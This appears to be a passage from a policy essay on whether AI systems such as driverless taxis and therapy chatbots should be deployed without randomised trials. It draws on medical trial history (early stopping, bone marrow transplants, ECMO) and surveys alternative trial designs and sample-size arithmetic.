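When a sponsor says that nobody can run a controlled trial of its system, the decision-maker should ask why, because the answer bears on whether to permit the system at all. People usually give one of three reasons: the benefit is so evident that it would be wrong to withhold the system from a control group, the risk is so great that researchers should not impose it on anyone, or the trial is impossible because the harm is too rare or too few people would join.

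If a trial would be unethical because the benefit is already evident, that supports deployment, but only if the existing evidence is as good as a trial would have provided. If the trial would be unacceptably risky, the risk counts at least as much against deployment, which usually exposes more people, with less consent and less monitoring. If a trial is impossible, that is not by itself a reason for or against deployment, because the trial would be just as impossible if the system were dangerous.

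Some sponsors give reasons for not testing that seem to conflict. If a company says that its system's benefit is obvious, but also that a trial would take a century to detect it, the company should explain how it detected the benefit. The two claims may be compatible, for instance if the system obviously reduces injuries but a trial would take a century to show that it reduces deaths.

### Evident benefit and the early-stopping analogy

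Slotkin's case for driverless cars relies on evident benefit. When monitors end a drug trial early for that reason, they have a stopping rule and a randomised control group, but the fleet data have neither. The practice Slotkin describes is for ending a trial already under way, so it doesn't justify skipping one.

The Green Book's complaint that a drug trial with so many deaths would have been halted has a similar gap. A reader of Schneier's post objected that monitors don't halt a drug trial merely because patients die in it. They halt it, roughly, when more patients die on the treatment than in the control group. Without a control group, nobody can apply that rule to a road test.

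Even real trials tend to overestimate a treatment's benefit when they are stopped early. Suppose a drug truly cuts deaths by 20%. Halfway through, some trials of it will show a 5% cut and others a 40% cut by chance. If monitors stop only the trials that show at least a 35% cut, every stopped trial will show a benefit well above the true one.

Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010) measured the size of this exaggeration in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*. They compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 that had not, covering the same 63 questions. The relative risk (the risk of the outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it) was on average 0.71 times as high in the early-stopped trials as in the others. If the other trials found a 20% reduction in risk, the early-stopped ones would typically show 43%, and a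 treatment with no effect would appear to cut risk by 29%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the pooled results of the trials that had not stopped early showed no statistically significant benefit.

The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks. A formal stopping rule gave no extra protection once the researchers adjusted for the number of events.

Several statisticians disputed this in letters to the journal. Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010) argued that Bassler and colleagues had sorted the trials by their results, which is like moving the patients who did well into the treatment group and concluding that the treatment works. Goodman, Berry and Wittes added that estimates from a sound stopping procedure are nearly unbiased on average, and that pooling all the trials, including those that stopped early, corrects the overestimates. Bassler and two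 colleagues replied that they had also compared the early-stopped trials with all the trials pooled together, and that the early-stopped trials still looked better, with a ratio of 0.85 instead of 0.71.

The critics have a good point about the procedure as a whole, but a decision-maker usually has one striking result and no others to average it with. Goodman and colleagues recommend shrinking the estimate in that situation. Someone who chooses the taxi data *because* they are striking has also selected a high result, without even a rule to limit how often that happens.

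How much this exaggeration matters depends on the size of the effect. The study behind the clinicians' letter found a rate ratio of 0.15 for serious-injury crashes. If that figure were exaggerated as much as Bassler and colleagues found on average, the true ratio would be about 0.21 (0.15 ÷ 0.71), still a very large benefit. A claimed 20% reduction would vanish under the same correction. This is only a rough check, because nobody has shown that fleet data are exaggerated by the same amount as early-stopped trials. But it suggests that confounding is a bigger worry for Slotkin's argument than this kind of exaggeration.

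Stopping a trial early can still be right when the estimated benefit is too high. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming wrote that it would raise serious ethical concerns to keep randomising patients to a clearly inferior treatment just to measure a life-saving benefit more precisely, and that statisticians can adjust the estimate afterwards. That seems correct, so an operator can argue from evident benefit without knowing whether its cars prevent 70% or 85% of serious injuries, provided that independent experts who have seen the data no longer doubt that the cars prevent many of them.

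### The breast cancer transplants

Doctors have been confident enough to bypass trials before, with bad results. In the late 1980s, they began treating breast cancer with doses of chemotherapy high enough to destroy the patient's bone marrow, which they then replaced with marrow or stem cells collected from her beforehand. The evidence came from limited studies, according to Oncology News International's *The breast cancer HDCT/transplant debacle*. The treatment seemed a reasonable last chance for women with few other options.

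Some disputes over access reached American courts. *When There Are No Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lerner and Robertson, 2006) describes judges in the 1990s who had to rule on the treatment without sound medical evidence, and so could not act as a check on a procedure that was ineffective and sometimes life-threatening.

Wide access then made evidence harder to get. A woman who could have the transplant outside a trial had little reason to join one and risk ending up in the control group. Enrolling some 1,000 women in two studies took seven years instead of the expected three or so, according to Testing Treatments, a website about fair tests of medical care. Critics also called the trials unethical, according to a blog summary by Doctor Skeptic (2013) of an article by the physician Gilbert Welch. Four randomised trials presented in 1999 showed no benefit over standard treatment.

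By then some 30,000 women had had the transplant. If the two slow studies gave it to half their participants, about 500 women received it in research that could show whether it worked, or one for every 60 who received it outside such research. People who thought it unethical to put women in the control group were unknowingly defending the more dangerous treatment.

Later research complicated the result a little. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in a *Correction* to their own review, describe a pooled analysis of 15 randomised trials in women whose cancer had not spread widely but was likely to return. The transplants delayed relapse but did not lengthen life overall, so anyone using relapse as a surrogate for survival would have called the treatment a success. In one subgroup, women whose tumours lacked both hormone receptors and the protein HER2, the risk of death was 33% lower. Subgroup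 results are often flukes, but if this one is real, full trials in the early 1990s might have shown which women would benefit.

The millions of miles of crash records for driverless taxis are arguably much better evidence than the early transplant studies. As with transplants, though, recruiting a control group becomes very hard once everyone can have the system, so a city that wants a trial should arrange it before opening its streets to every operator.

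### Risk too great to impose

If researchers refuse to try a system on a few hundred volunteers because it is too dangerous, it would be strange to sell it to a million people. *Who's Afraid of Policy Experiments?* (Dur, Non and colleagues, 2023) provides a simple model for testing this reasoning. The model was designed to predict when voters would support a trial of a public policy, but it fits AI systems well enough.

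The model has two periods. A system works with probability *p* and then gives each exposed person a benefit *B* per period. Otherwise it costs each of them *C*. Immediate deployment exposes everyone in both periods. A trial exposes a fraction *x* of the population in the first period, and the system goes to everyone in the second period only if it worked. Leaving out people's personal tastes for the policy and for experiments, the expected gains per head are:

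Deployment: 2[*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*]

Trial: *x*[*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*] + *pB*

If the system is harmful and the trial covers 1% of people, deployment does 200 times as much harm as the trial. More importantly, deployment is worthwhile only if the term in square brackets is positive, and in that case the trial is worthwhile too. So in this model, a trial can't be too risky to run if deployment is acceptable. But a trial can easily be acceptable when deployment is too risky. A system that will probably do harm may deserve a small trial, because the trial could reveal that it works.

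The model leaves out any harm that the trial itself adds. A research ethics board might reject a trial because it includes a needless biopsy, or because it would take away a service that people in the control group already use. Neither objection counts against deployment, so the decision-maker should find out whether the board objected to the system or to some other part of the trial.

It also assumes that benefit and harm grow in proportion to the number of people exposed. Supporters sometimes argue that benefits at scale can outweigh risks that a small trial could never justify. If each person's expected harm exceeds their expected benefit, exposing more people increases the net harm. Their argument works if the balance per person improves with scale, as it does with a vaccine that also protects the unvaccinated by slowing the spread of a disease. Driverless cars might have a similar effect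 if they avoid one another better than they avoid human drivers. But the sponsor needs evidence of this effect, and scale could also worsen the balance, since a software fault in a large fleet can affect thousands of cars at once.

A different objection appeals to personal choice. Governments let people climb mountains, although no board would let researchers assign volunteers to a dangerous peak at random. This is a real exception, because climbers value the climb for its own sake and accept the danger that comes with it. A company could defend a risky product in the same way, but it would then be defending its customers' freedom and would have to drop the claim that the product makes them safer. Choice also doesn't clearly favour deployment over a trial. Trial participants choose too, usually after someone has explained the risks, whereas a passenger who hails a taxi on a phone may know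 hardly anything about its safety record. People who share the road with the taxi, such as cyclists, don't choose the risk in either a trial or a deployment.

Regulators also have different duties from researchers. A regulator who refuses a permit is partly responsible for the people who go on dying in ordinary crashes, and may have to accept a dangerous system because the alternative is worse. That is a good reason to compare risks, but a careful ethics board already compares them, because it counts only the danger a trial adds. If experts expect a driverless taxi to injure fewer people than a human-driven one, the board has no reason to reject the trial merely because taxis can kill. If they expect it to injure more, the regulator should be at least as worried as the board.

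The regulator also has duties to the people a researcher would have to protect. Binik and colleagues derive the ethics of group trials from the state's duty to its citizens, and that duty still applies when the state issues a permit instead of approving a study. The inference from trial to deployment therefore holds in most cases despite these objections, as long as the danger comes from the system itself and its sponsor claims a safety benefit.

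### When a trial cannot be carried out

The usual practical objection to trials of driverless cars is that serious harm is too rare. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper whose abstract Schneier quotes, calculated that demonstrating the cars' reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions, depending on the outcome measured. The fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years. The paper concluded that developers could not show their cars were safe by test driving alone before releasing them, and called for rules that could adapt as evidence arrived.

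The difficulty of testing whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers does not count in favour of the cars. Deaths per mile are rare whether a car is slightly safer or slightly more dangerous than a human driver, and it takes a similar distance to detect the difference in either case. A sponsor who treats this difficulty as a reason for approval has to explain why a company with a worse car could not use the same argument.

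Whether a trial is possible also depends on when it is run and which outcome it measures. Fleets are far larger than they were in 2016, injuries are more common than deaths, and a study that begins after a limited release can cover distances that no test programme could. The transplant trials were difficult because doctors and courts had already made the treatment available. A decision-maker who is told that a trial is impossible should ask which outcome it could not measure, how long that will remain true, and whether the sponsor's own plans are part of the cause.

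### Whether people object to the comparison itself

Officials may also rule out a trial because they expect the public to object to it. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, found some support for this in 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one study, participants read about a hospital director who wanted to prevent infections by showing doctors a list of safety precautions. Some read that the director had printed the list on every doctor's badge, some that the director had hung it as a poster in every room, and some that the director had assigned patients at random to one or the other. On a five-point scale of appropriateness, the badges scored 3.93 and the posters 4.35, but the experiment scored 2.74.

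The studies also included two policies for designing driverless cars. About 12% of participants objected to one policy and 19% to the other, while 28% objected to an experiment comparing them.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, pointed out that such figures can arise even if nobody dislikes experiments. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, a dessert containing either one is objectionable to 30%, but an experiment that hands out both desserts at random is objectionable to 60%. A fair test compares each person's rating of the experiment with their rating of the option they like least. Meyer and colleagues had asked each participant about only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated the missing ratings for seven of the nine scenarios. With those estimates, the experiments scored 3.48 on average and the least-liked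 options 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. The driverless-car figures fit this explanation well, since the 12% and 19% who objected to the individual options add up to slightly more than the 28% who objected to the experiment.

In reply, Heck, Chabris and colleagues asked 1,955 people to rate two policies and an experiment comparing them (*Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, 2020). In four of five scenarios, participants rated the experiment below the policy they liked less. The exception was driverless cars, where the experiment scored 3.62 against 3.31 for the less-liked policy, and 42% of participants ranked the experiment best.

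Later work has not settled the general question. In *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, Mažar and two co-authors (2023) reported seven replications with 5,200 people. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, the effect appeared only in the exact copy of an earlier study, not in the six replications that varied the wording or setting. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, objected that those six changed too many things at once to show which change mattered. Vogt, Heck and colleagues, in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, later surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 laypeople and found the aversion again in most scenarios, though not for trials of new COVID-19 drugs and vaccines. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% of people rated the experiment below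 both of the options it compared.

People may not choose the option they call appropriate. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans about two ways of persuading poor households to replace old refrigerators. Only 39% called a randomised comparison the most moral option. In a separate group, whose votes could decide what happened to 200 real households, 72% chose it, as did 67% of a small sample of policy experts. The stakes were low, so this is weak evidence about a trial in which people might die.

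Dur and colleagues came closer to the choice a city faces by asking a representative sample of Dutch voters to compare a trial with adopting a policy and with doing nothing. A majority approved of the trial for five of six policies, and respondents rated it below both alternatives in only 4% of cases. Politicians may be a bigger obstacle than voters. *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* reports that policymakers wanted fewer experiments after one showed that a popular programme didn't work.

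Some people clearly dislike randomised comparisons, at least in hospitals, but the better evidence on driverless cars suggests otherwise. An official who says that residents would never accept a trial should ask them, and also ask whether they would accept the same cars on every street without a trial.

### Deployment as an experiment

Meyer and colleagues found that people thought about consent inconsistently. In the studies where they analysed written comments, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or even told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a manager imposing an untested policy on everyone made that complaint, although nobody had asked those people either.

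The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that introducing a new technology is a social experiment, because some of its effects become known only when people use it. In *Autonomous Cars as Social Experiment?*, a teaching case published by Oxford University Press, Robert Reed applies the idea to driverless cars, which he calls an experiment "few of us have consented to join". Reed describes the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, who had not agreed to take part in a test. The car's sensors detected her six seconds before the crash, but the software did not recognise the need to slow down until 1.6 seconds before it.

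An ordinary deployment has the uncertainty of an experiment but usually lacks a control group and a plan for learning from the results. Its sponsor should therefore answer some of the questions a researcher would face, such as who is watching for harm and who has the power to stop it. Not every deployment is wrong, since otherwise nobody could introduce anything new. A city can't get consent from every pedestrian, so van de Poel would look instead for approval by a democratically legitimate body, along with monitoring and gradual expansion.

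In a more specific proposal, published in Fortune in 2015, the attorney Jonathan Handel and the technologist Grady Johnson argued that the law should require each company to have an ethics board for self-driving cars, with members drawn from the company, the public, government, law and ethics. They worried mainly about how engineers program a car to behave when a crash is unavoidable, and feared that a lone programmer on a deadline or a lawyer trying to limit liability might make that choice.

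Such a board would be more useful if it also reviewed the claimed benefit to both pedestrians and passengers. It would need access to unpublished crash data and the power to block a launch, which is a lot to expect of a body attached to the company that wants to launch. Without something like it, research faces stricter oversight than deployment. A university would need a research ethics board's approval to randomise a few thousand taxi trips, while an operator could put the same taxis on every street in the city without that approval.

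## Trial designs that meet the ethical objection

Some ways of randomizing a trial avoid the feature that people object to. People who call a trial unethical are usually picturing one in which researchers randomize each person individually and deny half of them the system until the study ends.

| Objection | Design that may answer it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody should miss out on the system | Staggered rollout in random order | No comparison group remains at the end |
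| We can't give it to one person and keep it from the next | Randomising whole sites | Needs many sites |
| People should decide for themselves | Randomising an invitation | Needs a much larger sample |
| The control group would lose its usual care | Adding the system to usual care | Doesn't test the system as a replacement |
| Too many participants would get the worse option | Shifting assignment toward the better arm | May leave too few people in one arm |
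| Patients can't consent in time | Emergency research without prior consent | Strict conditions, and only for life-threatening illness |

None of these designs helps if the system is too dangerous to try on anyone. A staggered rollout would make that problem worse, because it eventually exposes everyone.

### Staggered rollouts and randomised sites

Suppose a city plans to admit driverless taxis to all 12 of its districts within a year, but the operator can prepare only three districts each quarter. The city draws lots to decide the order. Each quarter, analysts compare injuries in districts that have the taxis with injuries in districts that don't yet. Statisticians call this a stepped-wedge trial, because a chart of the rollout looks like a staircase.

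The design is easiest to defend when the operator can't serve everyone at once, because somebody has to wait and a lottery is a fair way to decide who. If the operator could launch everywhere tomorrow, the city would be delaying the service for the sake of the study. It would then face the doubt Binik and colleagues raised about whether a promise of later access justifies withholding something people ought to have now.

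A staggered rollout also mixes up the system's effect with other changes over time. Most districts have no taxis in the first quarter and all have them by the last, so an icy winter or a new speed limit could look like an effect of the taxis. Analysts can correct for this by comparing districts with and without taxis in the same quarter, but this is impossible in the last quarter, when every district has them. The city also needs the power to halt the rollout, because otherwise every district will have taxis before anyone has read the results.

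Researchers can instead randomly assign some sites to get the system and leave the others without it for the whole study. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, recommend this when an algorithm operates across a whole hospital, school or service centre and researchers cannot limit it to particular people. For driverless taxis, randomising by site would also measure harm to pedestrians and extra trips, which a trial of individual rides would miss.

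In a trial that randomises whole sites, the number of sites matters more than the number of people. People at the same site tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional person adds less information. If each site has m people and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many people as one that randomises individuals. With 20 clinics, 500 patients in each and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is about 11, so the 10,000 patients provide as much information as about 900 would if randomised individually. Recruiting more patients at the same 20 clinics could not raise that figure above 1,000.

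Wilder and Zhou acknowledge that a developer working with a single hospital or city can't randomise across sites. The developer can instead switch the system on and off in randomly chosen weeks. This suits a scheduling algorithm better than a taxi service, because people who sell their cars while the service is running can't easily buy them back when it stops.

### Randomised invitations and additions to usual care

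Researchers can also randomise only who receives an invitation, and let each person choose which system to use. For example, a city could post vouchers for free driverless rides to half its households. Anyone without a voucher could still pay for a ride.

The analysts then compare everyone who got a voucher with everyone who didn't, whether or not they took a ride. Suppose 50% of residents with vouchers use the taxis, compared with 10% of those without, and the voucher group has 2 fewer injuries per 1,000 people. The vouchers persuaded 40% of the residents who got them to use the taxis, so the taxis prevented about 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 injuries per 1,000 people persuaded. Comparing riders with non-riders would bring back confounding, because residents chose for themselves whether to ride.

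This calculation assumes that the vouchers affect injuries only by getting people to use the taxis, which would be false if the city enclosed a leaflet on road safety. The result also applies only to people whom a voucher can persuade, and they may differ from those who would use the taxis anyway and those who would refuse regardless. Because the invitation shrinks the measurable effect to 40% of its full size, the trial needs about six times as many people (1/0.4²), which rules the design out for most rare harms.

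If the objection is that a control group would lose its existing care, both groups can keep that care while one of them also gets the system. This design works for therapy software and for systems that give doctors a second opinion. But the result applies only to the system used alongside existing care. If a hospital sees a good result and dismisses half its staff, it has changed the care that both groups received and is relying on a claim that nobody tested. The design fits driverless taxis badly, because a taxi with a human supervisor at the wheel is a different system.

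In all of these trials, people in the control group may get hold of the AI on their own, which makes the two groups more alike and hides part of the effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the developer may also update the model halfway through, a problem that drug trials rarely have. It therefore recommends fixing the model version and monitoring what participants actually use.

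### Shifting assignment toward the better arm

Some researchers change the odds of assignment as results arrive, so that later participants are more likely to get the option that is doing better. In the oldest version, Thompson sampling, each patient's chance of getting a treatment equals the current probability that it is the better one. The investigator who was 83% confident after two patients would give the third patient an 83% chance of the new treatment.

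Two patients may seem too few to justify chances of three in four or five in six, and this is the method's weakness. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations of 200-patient trials in which one treatment worked 25% of the time and the other 35%. Thompson sampling gave the worse treatment to over 20 more patients than the better one in about 14% of the simulated trials, compared with about 7% for simple coin-tossing and 1% or less for several other adaptive rules. Thompson sampling did better when the trial was larger or the treatments differed more. So adaptive randomization can protect participants, but the choice of rule matters a great deal.

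An adaptive trial also needs outcomes that arrive quickly. If most participants have joined before the first results are known, few remain whose odds of being assigned to each group can change. Adapting would be possible in a chatbot trial that measures symptoms each week, but not in a taxi trial that measures deaths.

### Heart-lung bypass for newborns

The best-known use of an adaptive rule involved babies whose lungs had failed. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), a form of heart-lung bypass, adds oxygen to a baby's blood outside the body while the lungs recover. By the early 1980s the surgeon Robert Bartlett and his colleagues at the University of Michigan had seen it save babies they had expected to die, so they were reluctant to assign half of any new group to conventional ventilator treatment.

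The ECMO trial used a rule called randomised play-the-winner. It works like an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment, and each baby gets the treatment on a ball drawn at random. If the baby survives, the researchers add a ball for the same treatment, and if the baby dies, they add one for the other. The first baby drew ECMO and survived. The second drew conventional treatment and died. The urn then held three ECMO balls and one conventional ball, and all the later babies got ECMO. By the end of the trial, all 11 babies who received ECMO had survived, and the control group consisted of the one baby who died.

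Many doctors reasonably doubted that this was proof. If exactly one of the 12 babies was going to die whatever the treatment, there was about a 1 in 12 chance that it would be the one baby in the control group. Robertson and colleagues describe how the dispute discouraged the use of adaptive assignment for the next 20 years.

Researchers in Boston tried a compromise, which O'Rourke and colleagues reported in 1989. They would randomise babies equally until four had died on one treatment, then give all later babies the other. Four of the 10 babies on conventional treatment died, and none of the nine on ECMO. The next 20 babies all got ECMO, and one died. If four of the 19 randomised babies would have died on either treatment, the chance that all four would be in the conventional group was 5.4% (210/3,876). Some critics thought the case for ECMO had been so strong beforehand that the babies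 should never have been randomised. Others thought the trial was too small to settle anything.

British doctors then ran a full trial, published in the Lancet in 1996, that kept the odds of assignment to each treatment equal throughout. Its monitors stopped recruitment early, after 185 babies, because ECMO was clearly better.

| Trial | Deaths with ECMO | Deaths with conventional treatment |
|---|---|---|
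| Michigan, 1985 | 0 of 11 | 1 of 1 |
| Boston, 1989: randomised babies | 0 of 9 | 4 of 10 |
| Boston, 1989: later babies | 1 of 20 | none treated |
| United Kingdom, 1996 | 30 of 93 | 54 of 92 |

The Michigan doctors were right that ECMO saves lives, but less accurate about how many. In the British trial, it cut the risk of death by 45%, or about one more survivor for every four babies treated. The doctors' entry criteria were meant to identify babies with at least an 80% chance of dying under conventional treatment, but 40% of the babies treated conventionally died in the Boston trial and 59% in the British trial. Nearly a third of the British babies on ECMO also died, compared with one in 40 across the two American trials. The three groups of babies were not equally ill, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but an estimate of the benefit based on the early cases would have been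 too high.

If the babies in the British trial's control group had died at the same rate as those on ECMO, about 24 more of them would have lived. It is reasonable to think that the Boston results should have been enough, but the doctors' confidence was not good evidence that ECMO worked. The doctors who gave women bone marrow transplants for breast cancer were just as sure, also had striking early cases, and were wrong.

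### Emergency research without prior consent

Some patients can't agree to a trial because they are unconscious and will die without treatment in the next few minutes. Since 1996 a US rule, 21 CFR 50.24, has allowed research ethics boards to approve trials of medical products in such cases without consent beforehand. A doctor who has no part in the study must agree, and the board must find that:

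- the patients are in a life-threatening situation, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and a trial is needed to find out what works;
- they can't consent because of their condition, there isn't time to reach a legal representative, and nobody could have identified them in advance;
- taking part might benefit them directly, with animal or other preclinical evidence to support this, and the risks are reasonable given their condition and the existing treatment;
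- researchers could not practicably do the study if they had to get consent;
- the researchers will use whatever time the treatment allows to look for a representative, or else a family member who can object.

The researchers must also consult the communities where the trial will take place, announce it publicly before it starts and publish the results afterwards. An independent committee monitors the data. The researchers must tell the patient or family as soon as possible what happened and that the patient may leave the study.

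Software that guides the treatment of a patient in cardiac arrest might qualify, but a driverless taxi would not, because its passengers can be asked for consent and the pedestrians it passes are not already in danger. The rule is still a useful model for the treatment of bystanders, since it sets out what researchers owe to people whom nobody can ask. A city could hold the same consultation and make the same announcements before a taxi trial, even though no law requires it. Consultation is weaker than consent, and a city that consults people has to be willing to change its plans.

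### Randomised studies of algorithmic advice

When an AI system only advises a person, researchers can randomise whether that person sees the advice. Several have done so in places where both showing and hiding the advice were controversial.

Child-protection agencies in the United States receive far more reports of possible abuse than they can investigate, so some use an algorithm that gives each child a risk score. Critics fear that it will direct investigators toward poor and minority families, who appear more often in the records used to train it, while supporters think it wrong to ignore a warning that might save a child. The economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran a trial in Colorado that randomized whether staff screening a report could see the score. In a working paper, they report that showing the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by more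 than a fifth and narrowed racial disparities.

The staff did not achieve this by following the algorithm, since those who saw its scores were *less* inclined than the others to investigate the children it rated as high-risk. Based on notes of the staff's discussions, Grimon and Mills suggest that the score freed staff to concentrate on details of the report that the algorithm couldn't take into account. Nobody could have predicted this from a study of the algorithm's accuracy.

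Kosuke Imai and colleagues studied a similar score for people under arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin. The score predicts whether someone will miss a court date or commit another crime if released before trial. The judge received it in roughly half the cases, chosen by case number. In their 2023 analysis of 1,891 cases, the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what the arrested people did next. There were hints that it led to milder decisions for women and harsher ones for men it rated as risky. In a 2025 analysis, they found that the algorithm's recommendations did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate, and that following the algorithm alone would generally have been worse.

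In Kenya, the clinic chain Penda Health and OpenAI tested a system that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. The trial compared clinicians with and without the system across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the system. Errors in the notes are a surrogate outcome, and these clinicians' patients were not significantly more likely to say they felt better afterwards. A benefit to patients would have been hard to detect, because most people who visit a clinic recover anyway. When the results came out in 2025, Penda was planning a further trial with the health organisation PATH to measure patients' outcomes.

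These studies were possible because nobody lost a service they already had. A family in Colorado still had trained staff reading the report, and a patient in Kenya still saw a clinician. A trial in which the algorithm made the decision alone would be much harder to justify.

### Therapy chatbots

Many people with depression can't find a therapist, so it seems cruel to deny them a chatbot that treats mental illness. But a chatbot might give dangerous advice to someone who is suicidal.

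In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked its advisers about a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the committee wanted trials with stronger comparators than a waiting list and as few exclusions as possible. It also wanted researchers to measure patients' daily functioning, their scores on a standard depression questionnaire, and how often the chatbot misses a safety problem. The committee said testing should begin with clinicians supervising. It wanted much stronger evidence before anyone could buy such a chatbot without a prescription, and was very uncomfortable with unsupervised use by children.

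A waiting-list trial is a small staggered rollout. It meets the objection that nobody should be denied the chatbot, since the control group gets it a few weeks later. But it also makes the chatbot look more effective than it is, because people on the list know they are getting nothing, and any friendly attention might have helped them.

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, describes a trial in which researchers assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, or to a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users who had depression, but that figure compares users with themselves at the start. According to the published trial, depression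 scores fell by 7.9 points after eight weeks with Therabot and by 4.2 points on the waiting list, so about half of the improvement would probably have happened without the chatbot, though the other half is still a substantial benefit.

Staff in this trial read the messages in near real time. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate replies 13 times. The trial is therefore evidence for a supervised chatbot, which is what the FDA's committee wanted tested first. It can't show what would have happened without supervision.

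A trial with a tougher comparator had a less impressive result. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, assigned 540 adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to an AI app or to a digital workbook that taught the same material. Several of the researchers work for Limbic, the company that makes the app. People opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but after six weeks their symptoms had improved by about the same amount, so time spent on an app is evidently a poor surrogate for getting better. Anxiety fell further among users who chose the app's personalised sessions, but they may have been more motivated to begin with. The trial also excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves, which protected them but left no data on the patients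 a regulator most needs to know about.

Many people who can't get therapy already talk to a general chatbot, so a general chatbot is the natural comparator for them. The pilot trial in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison by assigning 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone.

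The evidence that AI therapy chatbots help is stronger for depression than for anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* pools ten studies of depression, with 1,301 people, and finds an average improvement of 0.40 standard deviations over the control groups. In eight studies of anxiety, with 1,161 people, the difference was close to zero. More recently, *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) summarises results for women during and after pregnancy.

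The FDA has not yet authorised a chatbot of this kind. Moen (2026) counted 1,614 AI devices on the agency's list in September 2026, and none used generative AI to treat a mental illness. Moen wrote the article, *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, for a company that sells a mental-health app. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Reuter (2026) reports in *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot* that the agency has also started a pilot scheme that excuses selected digital devices from some pre-sale requirements while their makers collect data from patients. Depression and anxiety are among the conditions the scheme covers, but only for devices that patients use alongside treatment supervised by a clinician.

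### Why a trial can test symptoms but hardly suicide

A sponsor might claim that its chatbot prevents suicides. The trials above could not have tested this claim, and a calculation shows how far short they fell.

Suppose that 1.0 in every 1,000 people like those in the trial would die by suicide within a year, and that the chatbot would reduce this to 0.7. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the trial's power) and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For two proportions p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each arm is then roughly:

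n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The first factor, about 7.85, comes from the chosen power and false-alarm risk. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.0007:

n = 7.85 × (0.000999 + 0.0006995) / 0.0003² ≈ 148,000

The suicide trial would need about 296,000 people, with 148 expected deaths in one arm and 104 in the other. A trial to detect an improvement of 0.40 standard deviations in symptoms, the average for depression in the pooled studies, would need only 2 × 7.85 / 0.40², or about 98 people in each arm. Every participant in that trial provides information because everyone's symptoms vary, but nearly all the information in the suicide trial would come from the roughly 250 people who die.

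Harm is just as hard to detect. If the chatbot raised the rate from 1.0 to 1.3 per 1,000, a trial would need about 200,000 people in each arm to have the same chance of detecting the increase. A sponsor's statement that no trial has linked its chatbot to suicide is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot is safe.

Researchers could use fewer participants by recruiting people at higher risk or following them for longer. At the same yearly rates, a five-year trial would need about 30,000 people in each arm, but by the end the chatbot would have changed many times and much of the control group would have started using another. Recruiting from the general population would be impractical because the US suicide rate is around 14 per 100,000 a year, and detecting a 30% fall would take more than a million people in each arm.

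Suicide attempts are more common than deaths by suicide. If 10 people in 1,000 would attempt suicide in a year and the chatbot reduced that to 7, a trial would need about 15,000 people in each arm, which is expensive but possible for a product with millions of users. The committee's request for the rate of missed safety problems is even easier to meet. If clinicians checked 200 messages in which users expressed suicidal intent and found that the chatbot had missed 20, the true miss rate would probably be between about 6% and 14%. A regulator could reasonably refuse to approve a chatbot with that miss rate. Approving one because it missed very few would mean assuming that users are more likely to live when it catches their messages.

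## Comparing outcomes without random assignment

When no trial design will work, analysts can still compare people who got a system with people who didn't. For many AI systems, these observational studies provide the only evidence about actual injuries or deaths. Some come close to what a trial would have found, but others get the direction of the effect wrong, and even a careful reader may not be able to tell which are which.

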